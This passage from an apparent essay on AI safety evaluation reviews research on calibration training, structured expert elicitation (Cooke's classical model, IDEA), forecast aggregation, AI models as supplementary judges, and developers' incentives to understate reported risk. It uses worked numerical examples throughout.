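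Few developers could copy this method. The project had thousands of volunteers to choose from, and its average forecaster had answered 65 questions. A developer with 30 safety assessors has too few to select a top 2%, and would need many claims with known outcomes to identify even the best assessor.

A company that chose its assessors by testing their abilities, rather than by their track records, would miss many of the best ones. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that the best forecasters were better at inductive reasoning, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics, and that they treated forecasting as a skill that needs constant practice. But in Chang and colleagues' analysis, training, reasoning ability, motivation and the number of revisions together explained only 10–20% of the differences in accuracy between people.

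### Recent tests of shorter training

Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The three-to-four-hour online course combined instruction with repeated tests and feedback. In one exercise, people choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning it on the spin of a wheel whose odds match their stated confidence. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence. In another exercise, they assume their answer is wrong and explain why.

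Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger, and gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities. There was no untrained group for comparison. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and improved greatly after it. On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and more so after it.

Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but the final figure is so low because two opposite errors nearly cancelled out. Kelly and Mandel's other averages imply that after the course the analysts were still at least 14 points overconfident in their ranges and at least 12 points underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence in general without making them better judges of when they were likely to be right.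 They note that the course materials give much more attention to overconfidence than to underconfidence.

In the earlier study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, the analysts' main fault was underconfidence, so this course might have made those forecasts less accurate. A developer would therefore need to find out whether its assessors are overconfident or underconfident before choosing a course for them.

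Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, used a more realistic task, in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Comparing students with similar characteristics, they found that under 30 minutes of the more challenging training exercise modestly reduced overconfidence. They describe their study as exploratory.

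Other researchers automated personal feedback for people who forecast baseball games and, in a second experiment, the results of a modified game of blackjack. The training made people less confident than an untrained group, which improved their calibration in the blackjack experiment.

In the largest of the recent tests, *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) found that neither of two types of feedback improved calibration. They asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another to choose the larger of two cities and state their confidence. One group received no feedback. A second group learned whether each answer was right and, after each block of questions, what percentage they had answered correctly. A third group also received a score for each answer and, after each block, a summary of their overall over- or underconfidence.

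The scores came from a rule Greenberg had designed for learners. It gives positive points for right answers, negative points for wrong ones, and zero for a 50% guess. Greenberg hoped people would learn faster if they could grasp their score within seconds, but Martin and Mandel's results suggest that a clear score is not enough.

### Learning from a cautious AI model

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) reports an experiment that tried to teach calibration by example. Researchers asked 300 beginners to judge the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. Participants judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each, and then another 100, seeing an AI model's prediction after each. Finally, they judged more cells with no help.

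All three groups of 100 saw predictions from the same model, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which matched the model's accuracy and were therefore often close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only the predicted cell type.

Average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other groups. The corrected probabilities were calibrated for a model that was right 94% of the time. Participants were right only about 70% of the time, so copying the corrected model's level of confidence would have made them badly overconfident.

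Participants mostly gave fewer extreme answers and did not learn which cells deserved more confidence. Their discrimination improved slightly, but not clearly more than in the other groups. As with the analysts' course, the benefit depended on people starting out overconfident. The researchers tested everyone in a single session on one task, so the effect may not last or carry over to other subjects.

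### Why feedback on one's own bias may work better

One outcome is little evidence of calibration. To judge their calibration, people who learn only whether each claim held would have to remember all their 80% claims and count how many held, which few do without help.

A score for each claim has the same problem. Suppose an assessor's 80% claims hold only 65% of the time. The Brier penalty is 0.04 for a claim that holds and 0.64 for one that fails, so the average is 0.25. Saying 65% instead would lower the average to about 0.23. That improvement of roughly 0.02 is small next to the 0.60 difference between a claim that holds and one that fails, so someone who saw the scores one at a time would struggle to notice the overconfidence.

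Personal feedback shows people how often they are right at a given level of confidence and which way to adjust. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives the example of someone who learns that their 80% answers are right 65% of the time and can then say 65% whenever they feel that sure. This would also explain why Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants learned almost everything from the first round of feedback, since hearing the size of their error again would add little.

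In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and found that feedback on their calibration improved it. Stone and Opel (2000) compared two kinds of feedback for people judging works of art. Feedback on their performance reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination, while teaching them about the subject improved discrimination but made them more overconfident. AI safety teams may face the same trade-off, because learning more about a model could raise assessors' confidence faster than their accuracy.

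But Martin and Mandel also told their participants whether they were overconfident, and this did not help. The participants may have ignored the summary or not known how to use it. When Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked people to predict the opinions of prospective jurors, ordinary calibration feedback also failed to reduce overconfidence, but an enhanced version did reduce it. Feedback probably works better when someone makes sure people understand it and change their answers accordingly.

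Learning the outcomes alone can sometimes be enough to improve numerical forecasts. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* reports that people who learned the true inflation rates became less biased and stayed that way after the feedback stopped. Giving them more feedback did not increase the effect. Feedback may have helped because someone who forecasts 5% inflation and sees 3% learns the direction and size of the error, which being told only "right" or "wrong" would not show. Safety assessors might therefore learn more from predicting a failure rate than from predicting whether it will exceed a threshold. However, feedback also made people's inflation forecasts more erratic, and in one experiment this cancelled out the benefit of the reduced bias.

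### Does the skill carry over to claims about AI?

The Good Judgment Project offers the best evidence that calibration training can carry over to new questions. An hour of general instruction improved forecasts on questions about elections, wars and currencies that nobody could have practised in advance. But the questions were all political or economic and shared the same format, and forecasters received regular scores.

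The evidence that training carries over is much weaker when the question format changes. Kelly and Mandel's two tasks drew on the same knowledge of city populations, yet analysts who improved more on one did not improve more on the other (the correlation was −0.06). Safety assessors have to give both ranges for failure rates and probabilities that a model falls short of a threshold, so they would need to practise each skill.

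Forecasts of AI progress are a more direct test of whether general skill is enough. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July.

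These results suggest that an excellent record of forecasting politics is not enough for forecasting AI. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because a forecaster's best guess can be wrong even when the range they gave includes the result. The errors also shared a cause, since faster progress than expected would push many forecasts off in the same direction. Anyone who habitually expected rapid progress would have done well in this period, whether or not they understood AI better.

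Forecasters had done better a year earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

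An error like the one on Cybench is especially worrying in a safety assessment, because an assessor who underestimates what a model can do will overestimate how safe it is. Calibration training might lead the assessor to give a wider range, which would be more likely to include the actual result. It would not raise the middle of the range, because that requires knowing how fast AI is improving. Forecasting courses could therefore add to technical expertise but not replace it.

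### What a safety team could expect

The benefit of training depends on how overconfident the team is initially. If its members resembled the untrained individuals in the Good Judgment Project, about 76 of every 100 claims they made with 80% confidence would be correct before training, and about 78 after. Few readers would notice the difference, and a developer would need more than 5,000 independent claims each from trained and untrained assessors to demonstrate it.

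Safety assessors could easily be worse than that. Moore and colleagues cite research by Philip Tetlock in which political experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 points on long-term questions in their own fields. When assessors judge the long-term danger of a model they helped build, the task is more like answering those long-term questions than making a three-month political forecast.

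The table shows how many independent claims made with 80% confidence a team would need for an 80% chance of detecting different amounts of overconfidence, using a standard 5% significance test. It assumes that outsiders or later tests settle 40 such claims a year, which is generous because many claims in a system card depend on each other or have no clear outcome.

| Overconfidence | Where researchers found it | Claims needed | Time at 40 claims a year |
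|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 points | Untrained individuals in the Good Judgment Project | About 710 | 18 years |
| 9 points | Average of earlier studies | About 170 | 4 years |
| 12 points | Tetlock's political experts | About 95 | 2 to 3 years |
| 20 points | The same experts on long-term questions in their own fields | About 35 | Under a year |

A team could therefore discover a severe calibration problem from its own work within a year, but would wait too long to learn about a moderate one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how to learn more from a few forecasts. In each of five areas, it names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that had about a 20% chance. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If AI managed nearly all ten, the forecaster would have good reason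 to suspect they had underestimated it, even though ten forecasts are far too few to measure calibration precisely.

A calibration record is harder to interpret when the claims depend on one another. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that people who do not learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a set of safety tests is trustworthy. If the tests are trustworthy, each of 20 claims that rely on them has a 95% chance of holding. If they are not, each has a 45% chance. The assessor should therefore give each claim a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 90%. But the assessor should expect either about 19 of the claims to hold or about nine, and would look slightly underconfident in the first case and very overconfident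 in the second. Neither result would show that the 90% was unreasonable.

Practice questions could give assessors the feedback that comes too slowly from real safety claims. Assessors could estimate several hundred past results they had not seen, such as how often other companies' models failed outside safety tests. An instructor could then tell each person how overconfident or underconfident they were on probabilities and on ranges, and repeat the test later with new questions. Because these questions resemble the real work, the skill should carry over better than from trivia, but none of the experiments described here tested this on people who assess AI models.

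Practice of this kind would also do little for claims about very rare events. The agency that ran the forecasting tournament avoided questions whose outcomes it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so the project's results provide almost no evidence on whether training helps people distinguish a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 10,000 one. A team that had become well calibrated at 80% would still not have shown skill at the probabilities that matter most for catastrophes.

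## Eliciting and combining the judgements of several evaluators

An organisation can measure how overconfident each assessor is and give the worst of them less influence on a joint estimate, instead of using training to change how confident they are. This is a form of expert elicitation, the general name for structured procedures for getting probabilities from people. Most panels need some such correction. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 gave statistically accurate ranges.

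### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed the "classical model" in the 1980s, and engineers and scientists have since used it to assess nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Experts answer target questions, which the organisers need answered, and seed questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, but the experts don't. For a safety team, a seed question might ask how many of 1,000 harmful requests an earlier AI model complied with in an outside test whose results the team hasn't seen.

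For every question, each expert states three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. For a well-calibrated expert, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to 20 seed questions should fall in the four bins.

The calibration score measures how badly the actual counts fit. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

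T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers in bin k, and pₖ is the share that should be there. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by luck. Analysts calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means that luck is a poor explanation for the expert's errors. The score reflects the strength of the evidence against an expert as well as the size of the errors, unlike the calibration error in Murphy's formula, so the same degree of overconfidence gets a lower score when there are more seed questions.

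An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges:

information score = average over the questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the plausible range that bin k covers. The plausible range spans all the experts' values and the true answer, plus a 10% margin on each side. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of an expert's 90% ranges.

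Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for the target question. Analysts score this combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and choose the cut-off that gives it the best score.

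### Five evaluators and one failure rate

The following example uses invented figures. Five evaluators estimate how many of every 1,000 harmful requests a new model will comply with after release. They first answer 20 seed questions about test results for earlier models. We fix the cut-off at 0.05 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Evaluator | True answers in the four bins | Calibration score | Information score | Weight | Estimate for the new model (5%, 50%, 95%) |
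|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 53% | 4, 12, 30 |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 41% | 3, 10, 25 |
| C | 0, 5, 8, 7 | 0.0002 | 2.4 | 0 | 1, 2, 4 |
| D | 1, 6, 8, 5 | 0.025 | 2.0 | 0 | 1, 3, 7 |
| E | 2, 6, 8, 4 | 0.068 | 1.7 | 6% | 2, 5, 12 |

Evaluator C gives the narrowest ranges, but seven of the 20 earlier models had failure rates above the top of C's range. If C were well calibrated, we would expect only one. C, D and E tended to underestimate failures, and they also give the lowest estimates for the new model.

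| Method of combining | 5% value | Median | 95% value | Probability of fewer than 10 failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the five evaluators' stated values | 2.2 | 6.4 | 15.6 | 68% |
| Average their distributions equally | 1.1 | 5.1 | 25.6 | 73% |
| Average their distributions by weight | 2.9 | 10.9 | 29.0 | 46% |

A developer that averaged the distributions equally could write that the failure rate was probably below 1%. With weights based on how well each evaluator judged the earlier models, that claim is slightly more likely to be false than true, even though the evaluators' individual distributions are the same.

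The first two rows also differ, although both give every evaluator equal weight. Averaging the stated values gives a top value of 15.6, but A and B both think there is a substantial chance that the true rate is higher. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, illustrate the problem with an example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives an equally narrow range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. In another of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true answer of 200.

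Most of the weight often goes to very few people. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions before estimating the risk of death for a series of hypothetical patients. Only two, both surgeons still in training, had calibration scores above 0.05, and they received 93% of the weight. The combined estimates ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with these weights. A company that used this method would have to accept that two junior evaluators could outvote everyone else.

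### Evidence for weighting, and its critics

The first tests of the classical model favoured it unfairly. They scored the weighted combination with the same formula and seed questions used to set the weights, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out. When the statistician Robert Clemen instead left out one question at a time and predicted it from the rest, weighting beat equal averaging in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

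In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke ran a larger test on the 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, scored the combined judgements on the other 20%, and averaged the scores over every possible split. Weighting did better than equal averaging in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the methods were equally good. Cooke and his co-authors later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and weighting did better in 42.

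These tests still score the combinations by multiplying calibration by information, and the weighted combinations scored higher because their ranges were narrower. On the questions held back, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal averaging, both close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated expert would average. In *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, equal weights also tended to give better calibration but much less information. A developer that mainly wants to avoid false reassurance may reasonably prefer equal weights.

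Other evidence doesn't depend on Cooke's formula. In the older studies, the true answer was closer to the weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million test predictions. These predictions reuse the answers to a few hundred seed questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. In the newer studies, the average of the experts' medians typically missed by 1.46 times as much as the median of their equally averaged distributions, and by 1.65 times as much as the weighted median. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking for whole ranges and averaging the distributions, which needs no seed questions.

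Weighting makes sense only if some experts are reliably better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If the differences between experts were luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones, but they didn't. The odds against such a difference arising by chance ranged from a million to one to a trillion to one. The advantage of weighting was also larger in panels with at least one very well-calibrated expert, so weighting can do little for a panel in which everyone is badly overconfident.

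The size of the weights is harder to defend than the exclusion of the worst experts. In the example, evaluator A's calibration score of 0.97 gives A more weight than B, who scored 0.62, but perfectly calibrated experts get scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the gap is no evidence that A is better. Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule and that the weights depend on which seed questions the organisers choose. Colson and Cooke reply that the combined score does reward honesty in the long run, but 15 questions per expert fall far short of that. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes Clemen's suggestion that the method probably needs more than ten seed questions.

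Calleo's objection matters especially for AI. The calibration score treats the seed questions as independent, but their answers often share a cause. If a new jailbreak raised every model's failure rate in the same month, evaluators who could not have foreseen it would miss on all those questions. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a cut-off meant to reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

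A simple correction divides T by the ratio of actual to effective questions. If the 20 seed questions in the example provide only as much information as ten independent ones, D's calibration score rises from 0.025 to 0.20 and E's from 0.068 to 0.31. D then passes the cut-off, the weighted median falls from 10.9 to 8.4 failures per 1,000, and the probability of a failure rate below 1% rises from 46% to 58%. A safety team should therefore draw its seed questions from different developers, dates and kinds of test, and report how much the results change under different assumptions about the questions' independence.

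### Private estimates and discussion

The classical model doesn't require experts to talk to each other, but the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") has them hold a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a probability that the truth lies between the two extremes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends asking for these four numbers to reduce overconfidence. A facilitator then shows the group the anonymous answers and leads a discussion of the reasons behind them. Afterwards the experts privately give a second set of estimates, which the organisers average.

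The evaluators don't have to agree. They discuss the question to share evidence and clear up different readings of it, and their second estimates stay anonymous so that junior members need not defer to senior ones, as *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains. The paper also says the protocol did well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop the protocol, reports that groups using it accurately predicted which scientific findings would replicate. Both results concern questions that were answered fairly soon, and they don't separate the benefit of discussion from that of averaging several people's estimates.

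Discussion did less for AI safety researchers in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an experiment in which ten of them scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. Researchers in one pair agreed with those in the other pair about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion and 49% of the time after it. Agreement rose only where researchers said they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. The discussions exposed simple mistakes, such as misread text, but did not produce a common view. The researchers were judging quality, though, and discussion may help more with questions that have factual answers.

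*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* says the protocol recommends averaging the experts' lowest, best and highest values separately, as in the first row of the example's second table. The primer describes the evidence on this as mixed and says that averaging the experts' distributions may perform better. Safety teams should probably average distributions, because Colson and Cooke found overconfidence with averaged values.

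Organisers can also combine IDEA with seed questions, as *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* did in a study of an oyster parasite. Two specialists helped write 15 seed questions and so could not serve on the panel. The organisers split the other 18 experts into two groups because they believed discussion works best with fewer than ten people.

### Averaging probabilities and when to push the average

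For a yes-or-no claim, such as whether a model crosses a capability threshold, the simplest method is to average the evaluators' probabilities. The Brier score of the average is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores:

Brier score of the average = average Brier score − variance of the probabilities

If five evaluators assign probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% to a claim that turns out to be true, their Brier scores average 0.06, where lower is better. The average of their forecasts, 80%, scores 0.04. The difference of 0.02 is the variance of the forecasts, so the more the evaluators disagree, the more averaging improves on picking one of them at random, though the best evaluator can still score better than the average forecast.

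An average can also be too cautious. Imagine that three evaluators start at 50% on whether a model is safe to release, each runs a separate test, and each arrives at 70%. The average is 70%, but there are three pieces of evidence behind it. Each test has moved the odds from 1:1 to 7:3. If the tests are independent, the combined odds are 7³ to 3³, or 343 to 27, which is a probability of 93%. Analysts approximate this by pushing the average away from 50%, which they call "extremising":

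new odds = (odds from the average)ᵃ

The exponent a is 1 if all the evaluators relied on the same evidence and 3 if each of these three had independent evidence. Extremising therefore helps when people hold different information and are not already overconfident. Evaluators at one company who have read the same test reports cannot be relied on to meet either condition, and there is even less reason to extremise after a discussion in which everyone shares their evidence.

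Extremising an average forecast by pushing it away from 50% can severely underestimate the probability of rare dangers. Suppose three evaluators begin with a 1% credence that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and each finds independent evidence that raises it to 5%. The correct combined probability is about 59%, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 5.2. Extremising the average of 5% with an exponent of 3 gives about 0.015%. The average should instead move away from the evaluators' starting point of 1%, which here means upwards. A developer that applied a formula tuned on political forecasts, where 50% is often a reasonable starting point, could conclude that the danger is less likely than the evaluators first thought, even though all three found evidence for it.

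### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI risk itself. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, led a project to estimate how much AI increases the damage from cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, such as ransomware against small businesses, with one basic formula:

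yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team split the chance of a successful attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then gaining higher privileges, and multiplied together the probabilities of completing each step given the one before. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine took part in a two-round IDEA exercise, with superforecasters leading the discussion. The exercise covered one kind of attack and required up to 50 estimates from each expert per round. Because it took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, the team used AI models as simulated experts for the other eight kinds.

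In seven of the nine cases, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing the figures lets critics identify which number they dispute.

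One critic disputed the approach instead, and suggested telling the experts everything known about the new model and asking them directly for the likely yearly damage. The critic argued that the formula leaves out important reactions. If attacks become very profitable, more people will attempt them, and defenders who lose a lot of money will spend more on defence. An expert can allow for this when estimating total damage, but not when estimating a single step. The critic also thought that easy agreement on narrow questions might hide a deeper disagreement about whether the formula was right.

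SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that each might picture a different attack when asked a broad one. Separate steps also show where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. It cited older research in which people judged better when they broke a question down. But it had not compared the two approaches, and it conceded that treating the factors as independent was a limitation and that errors in combining the steps might cancel out the gain from easier questions.

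Small shared errors grow quickly when many factors are multiplied. If experts overestimate each of ten factors by 10%, the product is 2.6 times too high. If they underestimate each by 10%, it is about a third of the correct value. Independent errors would partly cancel, but experts who misjudge AI's abilities will tend to err in the same direction. It may be best to use both approaches, putting each version to different experts and comparing the answers. A large gap would show that the formula omits something or that the experts have not thought through the steps. SaferAI has said it would like to do this, and a developer could easily afford it at $10,000 for one kind of attack.

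### Turning a staff survey into expert elicitation

A company that surveys its own researchers about a model, as Anthropic did with the 16 staff in the survey METR criticised, already has the experts for expert elicitation, but the survey would first need questions with definite answers. The company could ask "Of 50 research tasks drawn at random from last month's list, how many would the model finish without human correction?" rather than "Could the model replace a junior researcher?", which has no definite answer. It could then run the tasks to check the researchers' estimates.

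Staff would privately give a best guess and a range, read each other's anonymous reasons, and answer again. The company would also ask 15 or 20 seed questions, such as how earlier models did on similar tasks. Anyone who wrote those questions or had seen the results would stay off the panel, as in the oyster study. The organisers would decide how to combine the answers before seeing any, and would not fill in missing ones. They would publish the spread of individual answers along with the combined one.

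These procedures would take little time compared with testing a new model. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, suggest that organisations neglect them mainly because they have seen too few practical examples that fit their deadlines and budgets. A panel of only employees would still share the company's blind spots. Seed questions can reveal these only if they cover subjects the company has been wrong about before.

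### AI models as extra judges

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried adding AI models to them or replacing the experts with models. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found it promising that some AI risk estimates correlate strongly with those of human experts. They recommended using AI models within a structured procedure, as is done with people. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes such a procedure, cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings and were too high on average. Even a strong correlation would not rule out bias, because estimates that are always half the true risk correlate with it perfectly.

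For the one kind of attack that both groups judged, SaferAI's AI estimators gave probabilities close to those of the human experts but lower figures for quantities, so they estimated a lower total risk. The gap widened as the imagined AI became more capable. The AI estimators were also less uncertain than the humans. Nobody knows which group was right, but narrower ranges on harder questions are consistent with overconfidence.

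The five AI "experts" were all one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, given descriptions of five different careers. Averaging their estimates and running a second round did not noticeably improve the results, as one would expect if the five personas had the same knowledge and made the same mistakes. Extremising their average would be a serious error.

Published evidence on how well AI models forecast real events quickly becomes outdated. Murray and colleagues relied on a 2024 study that, by their summary, found models' forecasts reasonable but neither fully accurate nor better than those of the best humans. Models have improved greatly since, but greater general ability has not clearly improved their judgement about AI safety research. Baig and colleagues built their TASTE benchmark from 92 pairs of research proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one proposal. The best AI model, Claude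 Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. No other model, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did clearly better than guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%.

Some of the models' errors had simple causes. Baig and colleagues found that changing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave proposals too much credit for closely answering the question they had been written for, which the human researchers were told to ignore. Commenters on *TASTE* objected that the models could not discuss the proposals or search the web, and that the humans had only about ten minutes for each proposal. More effort did help Fable 5, which scored 48%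 at its lowest effort setting. The 77% also measures agreement between researchers, who may share mistaken tastes, so a model that disagreed with them could occasionally be right.

An AI judge that is right 60% of the time can still contribute a little. If a researcher who is right 77% of the time prefers one proposal and the AI judge independently agrees, the probability that the choice is correct rises to 83%. If the AI judge disagrees, the probability falls to 69%. The researcher's choice is still more likely to be correct than not, so the AI's vote should never overrule it, but a disagreement could be a reason to ask a second person. Three such AI judges would barely outweigh one researcher, and only if they were independent of each other, which is unlikely for models trained on similar data.

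Organisers can use seed questions to decide how much weight to give an AI judge on a particular subject. An AI model can answer hundreds of them in minutes, so its calibration is much easier to measure than a person's. The organisers would have to use results that appeared after the model's training data ended and keep it from searching for them, so that it couldn't recall or look up the answers.

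## Developers' incentives to misstate confidence

Training, seed questions and careful averaging can improve the estimates of a company's assessors, but the company can still publish a less alarming figure. Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is the best strategy only for a forecaster who cares about nothing except the score. A developer also cares about release dates, sales and lawsuits, so the fourth premise, that developers have reason to report what they believe, may not hold.

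### The best report for a developer with something to lose

Suppose the people who approve a developer's report have a credence of p that a model will cause a serious incident, and they publish a probability of r. If outsiders score the forecast, misstating p worsens its expected Brier score by (r − p)². Let k be what each unit of that loss costs the developer, for instance in lost trust. Let b be what each unit of reported risk costs it in delay, sales or liability. The developer then wants to minimise:

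cost = k(r − p)² + br

Raising r slightly changes the cost at a rate of 2k(r − p) + b. The cost is lowest where this rate is zero, which gives:

r = p − b/(2k)

If p is 5%, k is 1 and b is 0.02, the developer does best by reporting 4%. Its loss is then 0.0009, compared with 0.001 if it honestly reports 5%. The honest report minimizes the loss only when b is zero.

The formula subtracts the same amount from every credence, so with these values a developer that believed a risk was 1% would report zero. A logarithmic penalty would distort small probabilities less. If it were just strong enough that a developer with a credence of 5% reported 4%, one with a credence of 1% would report about 0.8%. With either penalty, outsiders relying on outcomes alone would need about 3,200 independent claims for an 80% chance of detecting that events a developer put at 4% really happen 5% of the time.

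Anything that makes a bad record more harmful to the developer raises k, such as insurers basing premiums on the record or customers consulting it before choosing a model. The chance that someone checks a claim matters just as much. If an outside laboratory tests a random 5% of claims, a developer that cares only about its score still does best by reporting honestly, but for a developer that also cares about other things, k falls from 1 to 0.05. The developer in the example would then report zero for any credence up to 20%. Restoring k to 1 would require a penalty 20 times as large for each checked claim.

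A developer's losses also jump at thresholds, as when OpenAI paused some internal work after deciding that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. If reporting a probability of 10% or more triggers a fixed loss of 0.0025, and k is 1, a developer whose credence is between 10% and 15% does best by reporting just under 10%. Outsiders with many reports could look for a suspicious cluster just below the threshold.

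Anthropic's August report allows a rare comparison of public and private wording near a threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the early-warning threshold. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The two statements are consistent, and Anthropic may have left out the doubt for brevity, but readers of the public version alone could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold.

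### Rain forecasts and bond ratings

Outside pressure can also make forecasters overstate a risk. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) examined 14 months of the US broadcaster's rain forecasts for 42 places. Overall, the channel overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September. Its near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but its forecasts below 30% and above 90% were poorly calibrated.

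In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. He attributes the bias to the audience, who blame a forecaster for unexpected rain but hardly mind unexpected sunshine. This makes b negative in the formula, meaning that the channel benefits from each percentage point it adds to the reported chance of rain. If b is −0.3k, a credence of 5% becomes a report of 20%.

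*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* attributes the earlier results to the channel's forecasting policies and tools. For example, the channel artificially avoided forecasts of 50% because, according to Silver, they look indecisive. Anyone could have checked the channel's forecasts within days, and Bickel and Kim had about 169,000 of them. Checkable claims and fast feedback were evidently not enough to remove the bias, probably because few viewers chose a channel for its calibration.

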